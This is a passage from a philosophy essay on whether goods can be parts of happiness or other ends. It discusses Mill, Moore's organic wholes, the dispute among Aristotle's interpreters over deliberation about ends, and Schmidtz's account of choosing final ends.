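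Both scholars accept that, on their reading, Mill speaks loosely when he says that people desire virtue for itself. *Mill's Utilitarianism*, an introduction to the essay in his *Collected Works*, argues more bluntly that if, as Mill holds, only happiness is desirable for its own sake, then no human disposition is, including virtue.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005) gives a better reply, which takes literally what Mill says about virtue. A generous woman who gives a present takes pleasure in the prospect of giving, not in the prospect of *getting pleasure*, and her wish to give doesn't derive from a wish to feel good. So giving is part of her happiness and not a means to it. This seems a much truer picture of generosity. If someone offered her a pill that produced the same warm feeling without the trouble of finding a present, she would not think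 it was what she wanted.

Moore agrees about the psychology but uses it against Mill. In *Hedonism* he imagines wanting a glass of port. The thought of drinking it pleases him, and that pleasure helps cause his desire, but his desire is for the port. If he wanted only pleasure, his desire could not direct him to port instead of wormwood, a bitter herb. He therefore distinguishes having a pleasant thought from thinking of a pleasure. The thought of giving pleases the generous woman, but what she wants is to give.

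So the more accurately we describe her, the harder it is to maintain that people desire only pleasure. Crisp makes the same point about Mill's theory of association. Even if people want virtue or money only so far as the idea of it pleases them, they still want something other than a pleasant experience. He also adapts a case from Derek Parfit in which a mother must choose between two futures. In one, her children succeed but she is distressed because she believes they failed. In the other, they fail but she is pleased because she believes they succeeded. She may well choose their success, even though it would make her miserable.

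Mill's defender could say that "pleasure" can mean an activity someone enjoys, not only a feeling. People call gardening one of their pleasures, and Mill himself calls music a pleasure. In this sense, the activity is one part of the pleasure and the enjoyment another, so giving could literally be part of the generous woman's pleasure. This works less well for the miser, who isn't doing anything with his money. It also takes Mill away from the view that only enjoyable experiences count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* notes that it isn't clear whether he was a hedonist about value at all, and that if he wasn't, he was not a utilitarian by his own definition.

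Widening the idea of happiness weakens the argument in another way. If whatever a person wants for its own sake counts as part of her happiness, then by definition nobody can want anything outside her happiness for its own sake. Someone who believes that justice is an end in itself could accept this and change only her vocabulary. It is hard to see how Mill can say both that virtue is literally a part of happiness and that happiness is pleasure.

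### Organic wholes

Moore accepted that good things have parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* he complains that philosophers had never named or properly recognised one relation between a good whole and its parts. He took the word "organic" from admirers of the German philosopher Hegel but dropped most of what they meant by it. An *organic whole*, in Moore's sense, is one whose intrinsic value (its value in itself, apart from its effects) differs from the sum of the intrinsic values of its parts.

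Moore's example is seeing something beautiful. Most people think a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value. Consciousness doesn't seem to have much value by itself either, since being conscious of something dull is often worth very little. Yet Moore thinks that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, so the value of the whole can't be the sum of the values of its parts.

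Some numbers make this easier to follow. They are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such things.

| What exists | Invented value |
|---|---:|
| A beautiful painting in a locked room | 0 |
| A woman's bare consciousness, whatever she is looking at | 1 |
| The woman looking at the painting and seeing its beauty | 20 |

On Moore's view, the parts do not become more valuable when they come together. The painting is still worth 0 and the consciousness is still worth 1, so the other 19 of the whole's 20 must belong to the combination. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist (2019), uses Moore's terms and calls this 19 the value of the whole "as a whole". Adding the values of the parts gives 20, its value "on the whole".

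If the painting is taken away, the woman is left with a consciousness worth 1, so 19 is lost, although the painting on its own was worth nothing. If the woman is taken away instead, all 20 is lost. These losses add up to 39, nearly twice the value of the whole, so the loss from removing a part can't be that part's share of the value. It shows only how much the value of the whole depends on that part.

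Shepherd explains that Moore wanted to refute the doctrine that only pleasure is good while keeping a central place for consciousness. Moore could do both by treating certain experiences as worth little alone but as necessary parts of something very valuable.

Moore rejects the claim that a thing can have value "as a part". He imagines a living arm that would be worth nothing apart from its body, although the body is worth a great deal because the arm is there. Moore thinks that saying the arm has value as part of the body is only a confusing way to say that the arm has no value but belongs to something that does.

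A part may even be bad. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, observes that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Someone who thinks the patch ugly might still defend it against a restorer who wanted to paint over it.

Philosophers disagree about whether cases like these require Moore's principle. Heathwood discusses the case of malicious pleasure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one man's suffering is worth −10 and the pleasure another man takes in it is worth 3. Adding these gives −7, which would mean that the pleasure improves matters. Most people think it doesn't, and many would say it makes matters worse. Moore can keep both numbers and give the combination a further value of −5, so that the total is −12.

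A critic can reach −12 by simple addition if the pleasure was never worth 3. Kant thought happiness is good only in a person with a good will, and on such a view, pleasure in someone's suffering might be worth −2. Both explanations give the same total, but they differ on whether the value of a part can change with its surroundings. Moore says it can't, because he thinks a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, and a cruel pleasure might have exactly the same ones as a kind pleasure. Heathwood also reports the suggestion that "being pleased", with no mention of what the person is pleased about, is too incomplete a state to have any value. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* uses the same example of malicious pleasure to cast doubt on Moore's principle.

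Other apparent organic wholes may only be cases of cause and effect. Some philosophers hold that a varied life is better than one in which every day is the same, even if the days are equally good. As Heathwood notes, critics reply that sameness causes boredom, and that this may be enough to explain why we prefer variety.

Even if the critics are right about all of these cases, we still can't infer that a part is valuable from the fact that the whole is. If a part's value can change with its surroundings, honesty might be valuable inside a friendship and worthless outside it. But that would be a further claim about honesty, and it wouldn't follow merely from honesty being part of the friendship.

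Moore was writing about what is good, but his point also applies to what people value. A woman who loves a play but sees no merit in its messenger's speech wants the speech kept, though she doesn't value it for itself.

Mill would not yet call the speech part of her happiness, because he reserves that description for things people desire for their own sake. By his account of association, it could become part of her happiness. After some years of good productions, she might recite the speech in the kitchen because she likes it, although it was just as much a part of the play on the first night.

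## Aristotle's readers from Greenwood to Wiggins, and their critics

In *Aristotle Nicomachean Ethics Book Six*, published six years after Moore's account of parts and wholes, the Cambridge classicist L. H. G. Greenwood (1909) used a similar distinction to interpret Aristotle. He wrote that a means to an end may be a component part of the end or wholly external to it. He thought Aristotle had never grasped how important the difference was.

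Greenwood distinguishes external from component means using the example of a pudding. The fire, basin and cloth are external means to it, while the suet, flour and currants are component means. In the case of happiness, looking at beautiful pictures may be part of a happy life, but going to the gallery is only a way to see them. The trip can be painful or unhealthy and still be worth making. Greenwood seems to assume that a component, unlike the trip, has to be good in itself. His pudding example suggests otherwise, since few people would enjoy eating suet by itself.

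Greenwood found only one place where Aristotle seems to notice the difference between external and constitutive means, the remark in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12 that wisdom doesn't produce happiness as medicine produces health. The Greek is so compressed that readers have to supply words, and it runs roughly "not as medicine health, but as health, so wisdom happiness". Most readers complete the middle phrase as "as health produces health", but Greenwood preferred "as health produces happiness". On his version, medicine is an external means to health, while health and wisdom are both components of happiness. Aristotle would then be stating outright that happiness has parts that produce it by being parts, though this depends on a word Greenwood supplied.

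Earlier commentators disagreed about what kind of means practical wisdom finds. J. A. Stewart thought it perceives how the elements of a good character fit together, so the means are components. Most others thought the means are always external. Greenwood concluded that Aristotle had both kinds in mind and conflated them because they shared a name. This is easy to do in Greenwood's own model of practical reasoning, in which the means to X ought to be done, A is the means to X, and therefore A ought to be done. The reasoning has the same form whether A is an external means, such as lighting the fire in cooking, or a component, such as adding the currants.

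Greenwood also wavers about what happiness is. He calls health and practical wisdom components of it, yet two pages earlier he says that the ideal end is contemplation and that moral virtue is only a means to it. If happiness is a single activity, most of the things people value can't be parts of it, a problem Aristotle's readers have argued about ever since.

### Golf on holiday

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Ackrill gave the best-known defence of the view that happiness has many parts in a 1974 lecture to the British Academy. The reprinted version, *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (Ackrill 1980), starts from Aristotle's claim that we choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. This is puzzling if "for the sake of" always means "in order to bring about". People can want a thing both for itself and for its effects, but Aristotle doesn't seem to be saying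 that virtue is enjoyable and also has happiness as a useful result.

Ackrill's examples are golf and holidays. A golfer doesn't putt in order to play golf in the way that he buys a club in order to play golf, because buying the club is a preliminary and putting is part of playing. Similarly, someone may play golf for the sake of a good holiday without expecting the holiday to arrive after the round, because playing golf is part of having the holiday.

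As Ackrill recognises, golf is more loosely related to a good holiday than putting is to golf. Every full round involves putting, or at least a green to aim at, whereas plenty of people have good holidays without golf. But for this man in this week, golf is part of the good holiday he is having. He may also play because he loves golf, and the two reasons don't compete, because a good holiday consists largely of doing things one loves. Ackrill says the same of happiness. Its main ingredients can be for its sake and still be ends in themselves, because happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves.

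On this view happiness is the most final end because it includes all the other final ends. Ackrill thinks that *eudaimonia* means something like "the best possible life", which explains why everyone wants it but people disagree about what it is. He says happiness is "a life, not the reward of a life", unlike comfort and prosperity, which are results that people can secure by acting.

Ackrill needs to explain away a sentence that seems to favour a single activity. In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, Aristotle concludes that, if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with the best and most complete one (1098a16–18). Ackrill argues that "complete" virtue here means all the virtues together, and he cites the parallel passage in the *Eudemian Ethics* (1219a35–39), where Aristotle contrasts complete virtue with virtue that is only a part. The parallel supports his reading,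 but Aristotle's words in I.7 still sound more like picking one virtue out of several than adding them up.

Richard Kraut, in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), objects that being part of happiness is not what Aristotle meant by "for the sake of". In the opening chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, bridle-making is for the sake of riding. Bridle-makers make something riders use, and the needs of riding determine what counts as a good bridle. Kraut generalizes from such cases that one thing is for the sake of another when it helps bring the other about and the other sets the standard for it. A part need not be related to its whole in this way. The passage in the *Politics* about houses and builders supports Kraut because, taken strictly, it rules out a part being for the sake of its whole.

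Kraut's objection is serious if happiness is merely a collection of everything worth choosing for itself. Adding honour to the collection would give nobody a reason to pursue honour, or any idea of how much to pursue, because the collection would depend on the value of its items and so couldn't explain that value. But a round of golf is more than a collection of shots. A golfer who is one stroke ahead on the last green putts cautiously, so the round sets the standard for the putt even though the putt is part of the round. If a happy life is organised in a similar way, it can also regulate its parts, for instance by determining how much of a week should go to friends and how much to work. Ackrill's examples therefore answer half of Kraut's objection, but they don't show that Aristotle would have described a part as being for the sake of its whole.

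Kraut holds that perfect happiness consists only of contemplation, and that the virtues of character are worth choosing for themselves although they lie outside it. Fuentes (2025), in *The Necessity of Practical Wisdom*, raises two objections. First, Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by suggesting that all goods converge on one end, which leaves little room for goods that contribute nothing to it. Second, a virtue that is good in itself but lies outside happiness conflicts with the argument in I.7 that happiness is complete. Ackrill had already raised the second objection against an earlier version of the idea.

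Fuentes is not satisfied with Ackrill either, because Aristotle says in Book X that contemplation is complete happiness. Fuentes proposes that practical wisdom is a stage people must go through to acquire theoretical wisdom. Aristotle says that practical wisdom doesn't rule over theoretical wisdom but sees to its coming into being, as medicine does for health. Money, a house and leisure also help people contemplate, but Fuentes thinks someone could, with great effort, contemplate without them. Nobody could do so without practical wisdom, just as nobody can solve equations without having grasped some rules of algebra.

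Fuentes's comparison with algebra could support either side. If learning the rules only prepares a student to solve equations, practical wisdom is a necessary condition of happiness and not a part of it. But a student who solves an equation is using the rules, and one could say that applying them is part of solving it. Fuentes adds that, for Aristotle, nobody who acquires practical wisdom loses it, so a happy person will have both kinds of wisdom. But the fact that they go together does not make practical wisdom a part of happiness, just as breathing is not a part of it in Aristotle's example.

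The strength of the argument about completeness depends on what happiness must include. Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, suggests that a happy life must contain everything that someone who had chosen happiness would think worth bothering with, but not everything that anybody might find valuable. A happy man who doesn't collect stamps is not missing part of happiness, even though it gives other people real pleasure. This seems sensible, but it makes the argument harder to use against Kraut, who could say that a life of contemplation has everything such a person would bother with.

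### Deliberation as a search for what would count

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, first published in 1975–76, Wiggins asked how a person works out what the parts of happiness are. The usual translation of Aristotle's phrase as "means" seems to imply that deliberation cannot answer this question.

Wiggins reads "things toward the end" as covering constituents of an end as well as causes of it, such as a cloak or a drug. One passage he cites for constituents is *Metaphysics* 1032b, where Aristotle describes a doctor's reasoning. The doctor asks what health is, concludes that the patient's body must be in a balanced state, sees that warmth would bring this about, and realizes that he can produce warmth by rubbing. Aristotle remarks that the warmth is either a part of health or leads to something that is a part of it. The rubbing is clearly a cause, but the doctor's reasoning starts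 from what health consists in.

Wiggins's other main argument is about choice, which for Aristotle is what deliberation ends in. Aristotle says that choice is closely bound up with virtue and distinguishes people's characters better than their actions do (1111b6–7). This would be strange if people chose only efficient means to ends they already had. Suppose three brothers all want to do right by their elderly mother. If they chose only which train to take when visiting her, their choices would show little about their characters. But one pays for a good nursing home, another moves her into his spare room, and the third thinks he has done right by her once she has signed over the house. These choices reveal character because they show what each man thinks doing right by her is. Wiggins says that bad people's choices show their misconceptions of the end, and so choice must extend to what the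 end amounts to.

The argument is good but not conclusive, because choice might distinguish characters even if nobody ever deliberated about constituents. In the *Eudemian Ethics* (1228a2–4) Aristotle says that we judge what someone is like from his choice, meaning from what he acts for the sake of. Even a choice between purely causal means can therefore reveal character, provided we know the aim. If a man gives to charity to be admired, his giving is a causal means to admiration, and his reason for giving still reveals something unflattering about him.

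Wiggins's positive idea has been more influential than his reading of particular passages. In technical matters, such as shipbuilding, people often know what they want and need only find out how to get it. In other matters, a person usually starts with a very vague description of what she wants, such as a satisfying profession, an interesting holiday or an amusing evening. She first has to find something specific enough to act on that would really count as what she wants and that she could bring about. Wiggins calls this a search for the best specification. She can start looking for causal means only once she has a specification, and if the means turn out to be impossible or too burdensome, she may have to go back and look for a better one.

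He also insists that the search can succeed or fail. He says that finding out what the end is is an intellectual problem and a task for practical wisdom. We wish for something because we think it good, rather than thinking it good merely because we wish for it. So a person who has specified her end badly has made a mistake, even if she gets exactly what she specified.

### A good life with one's family

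Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, wants a good life with her family. She has a husband, a fourteen-year-old daughter, an eight-year-old son, and a widowed father who lives across town. She works three evening shifts a week, which pay more than day shifts.

She can't usefully ask how to bring about a good family life until she knows which version of it she wants. More evening shifts would pay for a bigger house, and fewer would give her more time at home. Each would be an excellent means to some version of that life.

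Ruth first thinks the family should have dinner together every night. She checks this against her memory of last winter, when she was at home for six weeks with a broken wrist and they did eat together every night. Her daughter finished in five minutes and left the table. The best part of the day came at about ten o'clock, when the girl wandered into the kitchen and started talking. Nobody had planned it, and it wouldn't have happened if Ruth had been at work. So although dinner every night sounded right, it is not what she is looking for.

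She tries again. Perhaps she should be at home late on school nights, and they should all spend part of every Sunday with her father. She asks whether a year lived like this would *be* a good year with her family, or would only make one more likely. She thinks being in the kitchen at ten is a large part of being close to a fourteen-year-old, rather than a technique for becoming close to her daughter. The time with her father also seems to be part of a good year. Sunday lunch is only one way to spend it, and he might prefer a walk.

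Now she can look for causal means. She could ask her manager for day shifts, find out whether her father can manage the bus, and buy a folding table. Other people can judge better than she can whether some of these will work.

Then she finds that without the evening pay, the family can't afford its fortnight abroad each summer. She had thought of the holiday as a treat, but her husband says it is the only time in the year when all four of them are together with nothing else to do. This persuades her that going away together is part of the life she wants but going abroad isn't, so they settle on a week's camping. The lack of money has made her reconsider what her end consists of, and her answer raises a new question about means, which is where to borrow a tent.

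Ruth can stop when she reaches something she can do, which is to write to her manager. At the beginning and at the end, she would have said she wanted a good life with her family. But a month ago she might have accepted a bigger house paid for by night work, and now she would turn it down.

Ruth's reasoning depends partly on a causal prediction that her daughter will keep wandering into the kitchen to talk. If the girl stops talking at sixteen, Ruth will have to think again. But no prediction could settle whether those conversations are part of what she wants or a pleasant side effect of being at home. To decide that, she has to consider what a good family life is. She may later decide that she was wrong, for example if she realizes that she was in the house every evening but paid little attention to anybody.

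### Whether Aristotle meant it

Aristotle's unqualified statement in III.3 that we don't deliberate about ends, with its examples of the doctor, the orator and the statesman, remains an obstacle to Wiggins's reading. Several scholars take the statement literally, including Thomas Tuozzo in *Aristotelian Deliberation is Not of Ends* (1991). Jessica Moss's *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) also takes literally the sentence from Aristotle that gives it its title. On her reading, people have good goals because they have well-trained characters, and reasoning is responsible for the things toward those goals.

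In *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, Cammack (2013) argues against the view shared by Wiggins, Martha Nussbaum, Terence Irwin and others. She says they were trying to save Aristotle from an embarrassment. If reason only finds means to ends we happen to desire, then our ends are irrational, and Aristotle has to agree with David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Cammack thinks Aristotle doesn't need saving, because he could deny that we *deliberate* about ends without denying that we reason about them.

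Her first complaint is that this reading erases the distinction it is meant to interpret. If deciding what counts as the end is already deliberating about things toward the end, then "deliberating about the end" seems to mean nothing, and it is hard to see why Aristotle would have bothered to deny that we do it. Wiggins can reply that Aristotle denied deliberation about whether to pursue an end but allowed deliberation about what that end would be. Aristotle's examples, such as whether to heal or whether to persuade, are all of the first kind. Ruth never asks whether to have a good life with her family, but she spends weeks on what it would be.

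Cammack's point about vocabulary is harder to answer. When Aristotle discusses what happiness is, he writes of considering, examining, searching and defining. She knows of no passage where he, or any other ancient Greek author, uses the verb for deliberating, *bouleuesthai*, about happiness. The passages that Wiggins and Nussbaum cite, including the one about the doctor and the warmth, don't contain the verb either. Aristotle also says that deliberation is only one kind of search (1112b21–23). So when he tells us in the *Eudemian Ethics* to determine which of our goods living well consists in, he describes the kind of thinking that interests Wiggins but doesn't call it deliberation.

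Cammack explains this by what Aristotle thought deliberation was for. People deliberate about what is in their power to do or not do. An assembly can pass a law or reject it, and a general can camp here or there. Nobody deliberates about the solstices or, in Aristotle's example, the political arrangements of the Scythians. According to Cammack, human beings don't decide to have happiness as their end any more than they decide to be human, and doctors likewise have healing as their end by being doctors. Aristotle says that no one chooses to be healthy, only to take a walk or sit down for the sake of health (*Eudemian Ethics* 1226a8–16). English translations blur this by using "choose" both for the deliberate choice between options that he means here and for a different verb, closer to "pursue", that he uses of honour, virtue and happiness.

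She also thinks that Aristotle rarely speaks of *a person's* ends. For Aristotle, health is the end of walking, and victory is the end of military science. The only ends he gives directly to human beings are happiness and its constituents, and the only ones he gives to doctors or orators are those of their arts. Anything else we would call a person's end, such as a holiday or an amusing evening, is from that person's point of view a means toward happiness, so the person can deliberate about it.

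This brings Cammack much closer to Wiggins than the title of her paper suggests. Both philosophers treat Wiggins's everyday cases, the profession, the holiday and the evening, as proper subjects of deliberation. Cammack also grants that people may reason about the ends they don't deliberate about, quite possibly by specifying them. The two disagree about happiness itself and its main constituents. Cammack thinks that nature makes the same things seem good to everyone, and that bad people first go wrong by taking pleasant short cuts to ends they share with good people. Wiggins thinks that bad people have misconceived the end. Aristotle's remark that some people mistake the necessary conditions of happiness for its parts favours Wiggins, because anyone who makes that mistake has a wrong idea of happiness and not just a poor route to it.

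Both sides also cite the sentence in VI.9 where Aristotle says that good deliberation is correctness about what is expedient for the end, "of which" practical wisdom has a true conception. The Greek pronoun can refer to either the end or what is expedient. If it refers to the end, practical wisdom grasps the end itself, as Wiggins holds. If it refers to what is expedient, the sentence only repeats that deliberation is about things toward the end, and Cammack lists it among the places where Aristotle repeats this.

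Cammack makes the stronger case about the word "deliberation". But Wiggins is right that Aristotle expected people to work out, by thinking, what living well consists in, and that he thought some do it badly.

### Whether the idea is sound

In *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962), the Hungarian-born moral philosopher Aurel Kolnai reached a conclusion similar to Wiggins's, but he openly disagreed with Aristotle. He thought that if someone's end is fixed, finding out what will produce it is an inquiry into facts. Learning that the 9.14 train gets to York by noon, for example, is not in itself practical reasoning. Practical reasoning starts when a person asks whether being in York by noon is worth getting up for.

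Kolnai's examples are purchases and plans, such as buying a dress or an encyclopaedia, saving money, or winning the next election. He is interested in how people weigh one end against another, whereas Wiggins is interested in what a single vague end would amount to. Ruth did both when she weighed a fortnight abroad against her evenings at home and worked out that going away together mattered and the destination didn't. She could weigh them sensibly only after working out what the holiday was for. Cammack thinks Kolnai's final position is less radical than his title suggests, because his "ends" turn out to serve deeper "interests" or "themes", which makes them means in Aristotle's sense.

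Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, showed that specification doesn't depend on any of Aristotle's views about human nature. Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it is suitably related to motives she already has, which include loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires. He thinks it is too narrow to require, as a crude version of this theory does, that the action *cause* the satisfaction of some desire. People also reason about how to fit several aims together, for instance by doing one thing before another, and about which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. They also look for what he calls "constitutive solutions", as when someone who wants entertainment decides what would make for an entertaining evening. He acknowledges Kolnai and Wiggins in a footnote.

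Even people who share Hume's view that reason can't supply motives from nothing can use constitutive reasoning. But on Williams's account, it works only for someone who already cares about the vague end. His example is Owen Wingrave, in Henry James's story, whose family insists that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him there by reasoning, Williams says, he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family thinks. Similarly, no amount of specifying would give Ruth's evenings at home a point for someone who didn't care about their family.

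Williams doesn't treat a person's motives as fixed. Someone may imagine a plan more vividly and find that she no longer wants it, much as Ruth stopped wanting dinner every night when she remembered what it had been like. Motives can also rest on mistakes. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink what is in the bottle if it is petrol, even if he thinks he does. So Williams can say that a specification is mistaken if it depends on a false belief or a failure of imagination. Wiggins wants to make the stronger claim that a person might have all her facts right, imagine everything vividly, and still be wrong about what a good life is.

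On either view, something has to make one specification better than another, and this is hardest to explain when the parts of an end compete. Money can't measure everything, and Aristotle denies that knowledge and money have a common measure (*Eudemian Ethics* 1243b22–23). Wiggins agrees that there is no common measure, but thinks it is enough that a person who has to act can always ask which course is better from the point of view of living well. Such comparisons seem possible, since people can often tell that one friend is a better listener than another without a unit of listening. But this doesn't explain what Ruth should look at when she can't tell which course is better.

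Henry Richardson tried to supply the missing test in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). It takes Aristotle's practical wisdom as a model and proposes that a person should specify an end so that all her ends fit together as well as possible. She doesn't need a complete list of them, because a trained eye for the situation will bring the relevant ones to mind. Being at the dinner table every night fitted badly with Ruth's daughter's wish to be left alone and with her father's absence. Late evenings and Sundays fit both, and they let Ruth keep a job she likes. Giving up work would have given her more time at home but sacrificed another of her ends for no good reason.

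Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book on practical reasoning about final ends, presents specification as an alternative both to finding means and to applying a rule. If Ruth's end were the rule "always put your family first", she could only work out what follows from it, and she would have broken it the first time she stayed late for a patient. Richardson holds that our ends instead apply for the most part, so a person can fill in when, how and with whom without abandoning the original end. In plain cases, achieving the more specific end also achieves the original one, as when Ruth spends time with her family by taking a Sunday walk with her father.

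Fit is a plausible test for someone whose ends are mostly decent, but it is less help when someone's ends are bad and consistent. Mill's miser might decide that a good family life consists in everybody saving money together, and this would fit perfectly with the rest of what he wants. Richardson gives a partial reply in the dissertation, where he develops a second version of the theory from Kant, who thought that some ends, such as other people's happiness, are obligatory. If the miser must give weight to his children's happiness, his idea of family life fits much less well. But this reply depends on the obligation, since coherence among the ends he happens to have would not have been enough.

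In *Ultimate ends*, a later chapter of the same book, Richardson (1994) also considers the objection that ordinary people never think about their ultimate end and that philosophers invented it. He answers with two invented life stories in which people revise their idea of the ultimate end while deciding what to do. He admits that the stories are sketchy and that they invite a suspicion of circularity, since the characters begin with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments. His stories, like Ruth's, can make this kind of reasoning intelligible, but only people's own accounts of their decisions could show how often they reason this way.

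## Schmidtz's four kinds of ends, and ends adopted for the sake of the activity

Wiggins and Richardson describe how someone who already has a vague end can work out what it amounts to. Ruth, the pharmacist, never had to decide whether to want a good life with her family. In *Choosing Ends* (*Ethics*, 1994), Schmidtz asks how a person could rationally take on an end she didn't have before. Bertrand Russell had written that reason concerns the choice of means and has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends. Schmidtz works within Russell's picture, in which people reason from ends to means, and tries to show that they can still have reasons for choosing their final ends.

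### Three reasons for the same run

Schmidtz imagines waking up one morning and wanting to run two miles. If he wants only to be out there running, the run is a final end. If he wants to be healthy, it is an instrumental end. If he wants some aerobic exercise, it is what he calls a constitutive end, because running two miles would itself be aerobic exercise. He takes this distinction partly from Ackrill, whose example is a golfer who putts as part of playing golf. A constitutive end is a constitutive means that someone sets out to achieve.

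Schmidtz's run, like the suit in his example about clothes, is one way of realizing a more general end, so another form of exercise could replace it. A person need not value a constitutive end for itself. A man who hates running may still run every morning because he wants exercise and owns no bicycle. His run is as much a part of his exercise as it would be if he loved running, so the case is a good test for any interview meant to separate values from means.

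We criticize each kind of end differently. If the run is supposed to make Schmidtz healthy, we can ask whether it will, and a doctor might know better than he does. If it is supposed to be his exercise, we can ask whether it really counts as exercise. A two-mile stroll with a stop along the way might not. When several things would count, and practical considerations such as his knees don't settle it, he should pick one and do it. If he runs for the sake of running, neither question applies, because there is no further end for the run to bring about or be part of.

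Since the kinds can overlap, someone may have a practical reason to want a thing for its own sake. Schmidtz suggests that a person who eats broccoli because she likes the taste might be healthier than one who eats it for her health, presumably because she eats more of it.

Schmidtz accepts that Aristotle allowed deliberation about constitutive means, but denies that in choosing them we choose, or even deliberate about, our final ends. A man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. The point holds for the tie because the man already knows what a suit is. It is less clear for Ruth, who turned down a bigger house paid for by night work only after deciding what a good family life was. But she never asked whether to want a good family life, which is the question that interests Schmidtz.

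### How Kate came to want to be a surgeon

As a teenager, Schmidtz's character Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants a career and so the goals that come with one. Eventually she settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier end of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, meaning one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery, and people sometimes use it to describe how Socrates taught.

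Kate wanted some career and chose surgery, just as Schmidtz wanted some exercise and chose a run. But Schmidtz gets no exercise until he runs, whereas Kate has settled on a career once she has chosen surgery. Her *choice* of surgery is therefore a realization of her end of settling on a career. Her later work as a surgeon is not, because by then she is no longer trying to settle on one.

This is why Schmidtz distinguishes a person's reasons for choosing an end from her reasons for pursuing it. Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, but she pursues it because she cares about surgery. Similarly, Schmidtz's own love of writing may have helped him get a job at a research university, and he may even have known it could help in this way when he began to develop a taste for writing. It doesn't follow that he will stop writing when he retires.

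### When the further end goes away

Schmidtz thinks the difference shows when the further end disappears. If Kate is a surgeon only for the prestige and stops wanting prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon. If she chose surgery to settle on a career, achieving that end also makes it disappear, but she has as much reason to operate as before.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kate gives up wanting prestige but achieves the end of settling on a career. We need to consider both giving up and achieving each kind of end.

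Suppose that Kate gives up the maieutic end as well, deciding at forty that teenagers worry far too much about careers. If she loves surgery, she will still have a reason to operate the next morning. So Schmidtz's claim still holds under the fairer comparison, but only because surgery has become a final end for her. Someone who started running for his health and came to love it also has a reason to continue after he stops caring about his health. A maieutic end is special because taking on the new end achieves it, so it has already been achieved by the time it disappears.

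If, at seventeen, Kate had stopped wanting a career before choosing one, she would have had no reason of this kind to choose surgery. Her choice depended on the maieutic end, just as taking a tablet depends on wanting relief.

Schmidtz doesn't apply the test separately to constitutive ends, but his general rule covers them. Whatever a person pursues purely for the sake of something else loses its point when she stops wanting the other thing. Someone who runs only for exercise has no reason to run once she no longer wants exercise, and the same is true if she runs only for her health. So we can learn whether a person also values a means for itself by asking what she would do if she gave up the further end. But we can't learn from her answer whether the means caused that end or was part of it. Asking what she would do after achieving the end isn't a reliable way to find out either, as the cloak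 and sonata examples showed.

### Whether Kate really wants surgery for itself

One might object that if Kate chose surgery as a means to having a career, she must also be pursuing it as a means. Schmidtz replies that why someone adopted an end and why she pursues it now are separate questions, and that people's reasons often change. This seems clearly right, since people who join a choir to meet a partner may still be singing thirty years after they marry.

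Scott MacDonald suggested a subtler objection, that choosing something as a *final* end already means thinking it good in itself. If so, Kate's reason for choosing surgery as a final end would have to be the same as her reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz answers that we can easily conceive of the two reasons differing, as with his love of writing, so whether they ever do is a question about human psychology. His student may choose to major in philosophy partly because she expects to come to see it as good in itself.

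The answer succeeds, but it makes "choosing a final end" less direct than it sounds. The student can't simply decide to find philosophy good in itself, but she can sign up for the course and do the reading in the hope that she will. Schmidtz accepts this and says that we often settle on an end by habituating ourselves to it. He says that we come to love someone by growing into a commitment, not by an act of will. So people often choose a course of life that may or may not give them a final end.

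A critic might also say that Kate's original end never disappears, because she still values having a career. Schmidtz compares this to owning a car, which he always values but has to chase only if the parking brake fails on a hill. Kate can likewise value having a career without still pursuing one. This explains how her original end could have stopped guiding her, though it doesn't prove that it has. We might learn more by imagining that someone offers her an equally secure and respected career as an airline pilot. If she wanted only to have a career, she shouldn't mind which one she had. Schmidtz grants that some people are like this, and pursue a career only for money or to keep busy.

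The most serious objection is that Kate may pursue everything else for the sake of one broader end, finding something to live for. Schmidtz thinks that settling on a career, a spouse or a set of ideals is a way of pursuing this end, and that people rarely finish doing so. He replies to the objection by imagining that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion to him had been a means of having someone to live for, it should stop, since it no longer gives her that, and she should start looking for someone else. In fact she can't simply go back to thinking that there are plenty of other people she could marry.

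This is convincing about husbands, but less so about the retired man who leaves one committee and joins another within a week, since he probably did want something to do. But Schmidtz only needs to show that an end someone chose in order to have something to live for *can* become a final end, and Kate's grief is enough to show that.

Schmidtz's more ambitious aim is to show that nobody need have any end that she simply takes as given. He starts with survival, which most people want without having chosen to. Survival alone does not hold people's interest for long, so they look for things to live for, and having these strengthens their will to survive. Survival in turn becomes useful because it lets them pursue what they live for. Each end now has a justification, and Schmidtz thinks that if every link in a chain is justified, so is the whole chain.

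But a chain like this could support some unattractive ends. A swindler may find that swindling gives him plenty to live for, and that this keeps him alive to swindle. Schmidtz claims only to have shown how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". He can still criticize a drug habit because it would leave a man less able to care about anything else, or a grandmaster's devotion to chess because it may have stunted his capacity to find other things important. But these criticisms concern how much the person has to live for, so a swindler with plenty to live for might escape them.

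### Ends that give people something to do

Schmidtz observes that people who build model ships want a beautiful ship, but they also want the work to be delicate and difficult. If a ship took only a moment to assemble, there would be no point in building one. So they want the end partly for the sake of the work it requires.

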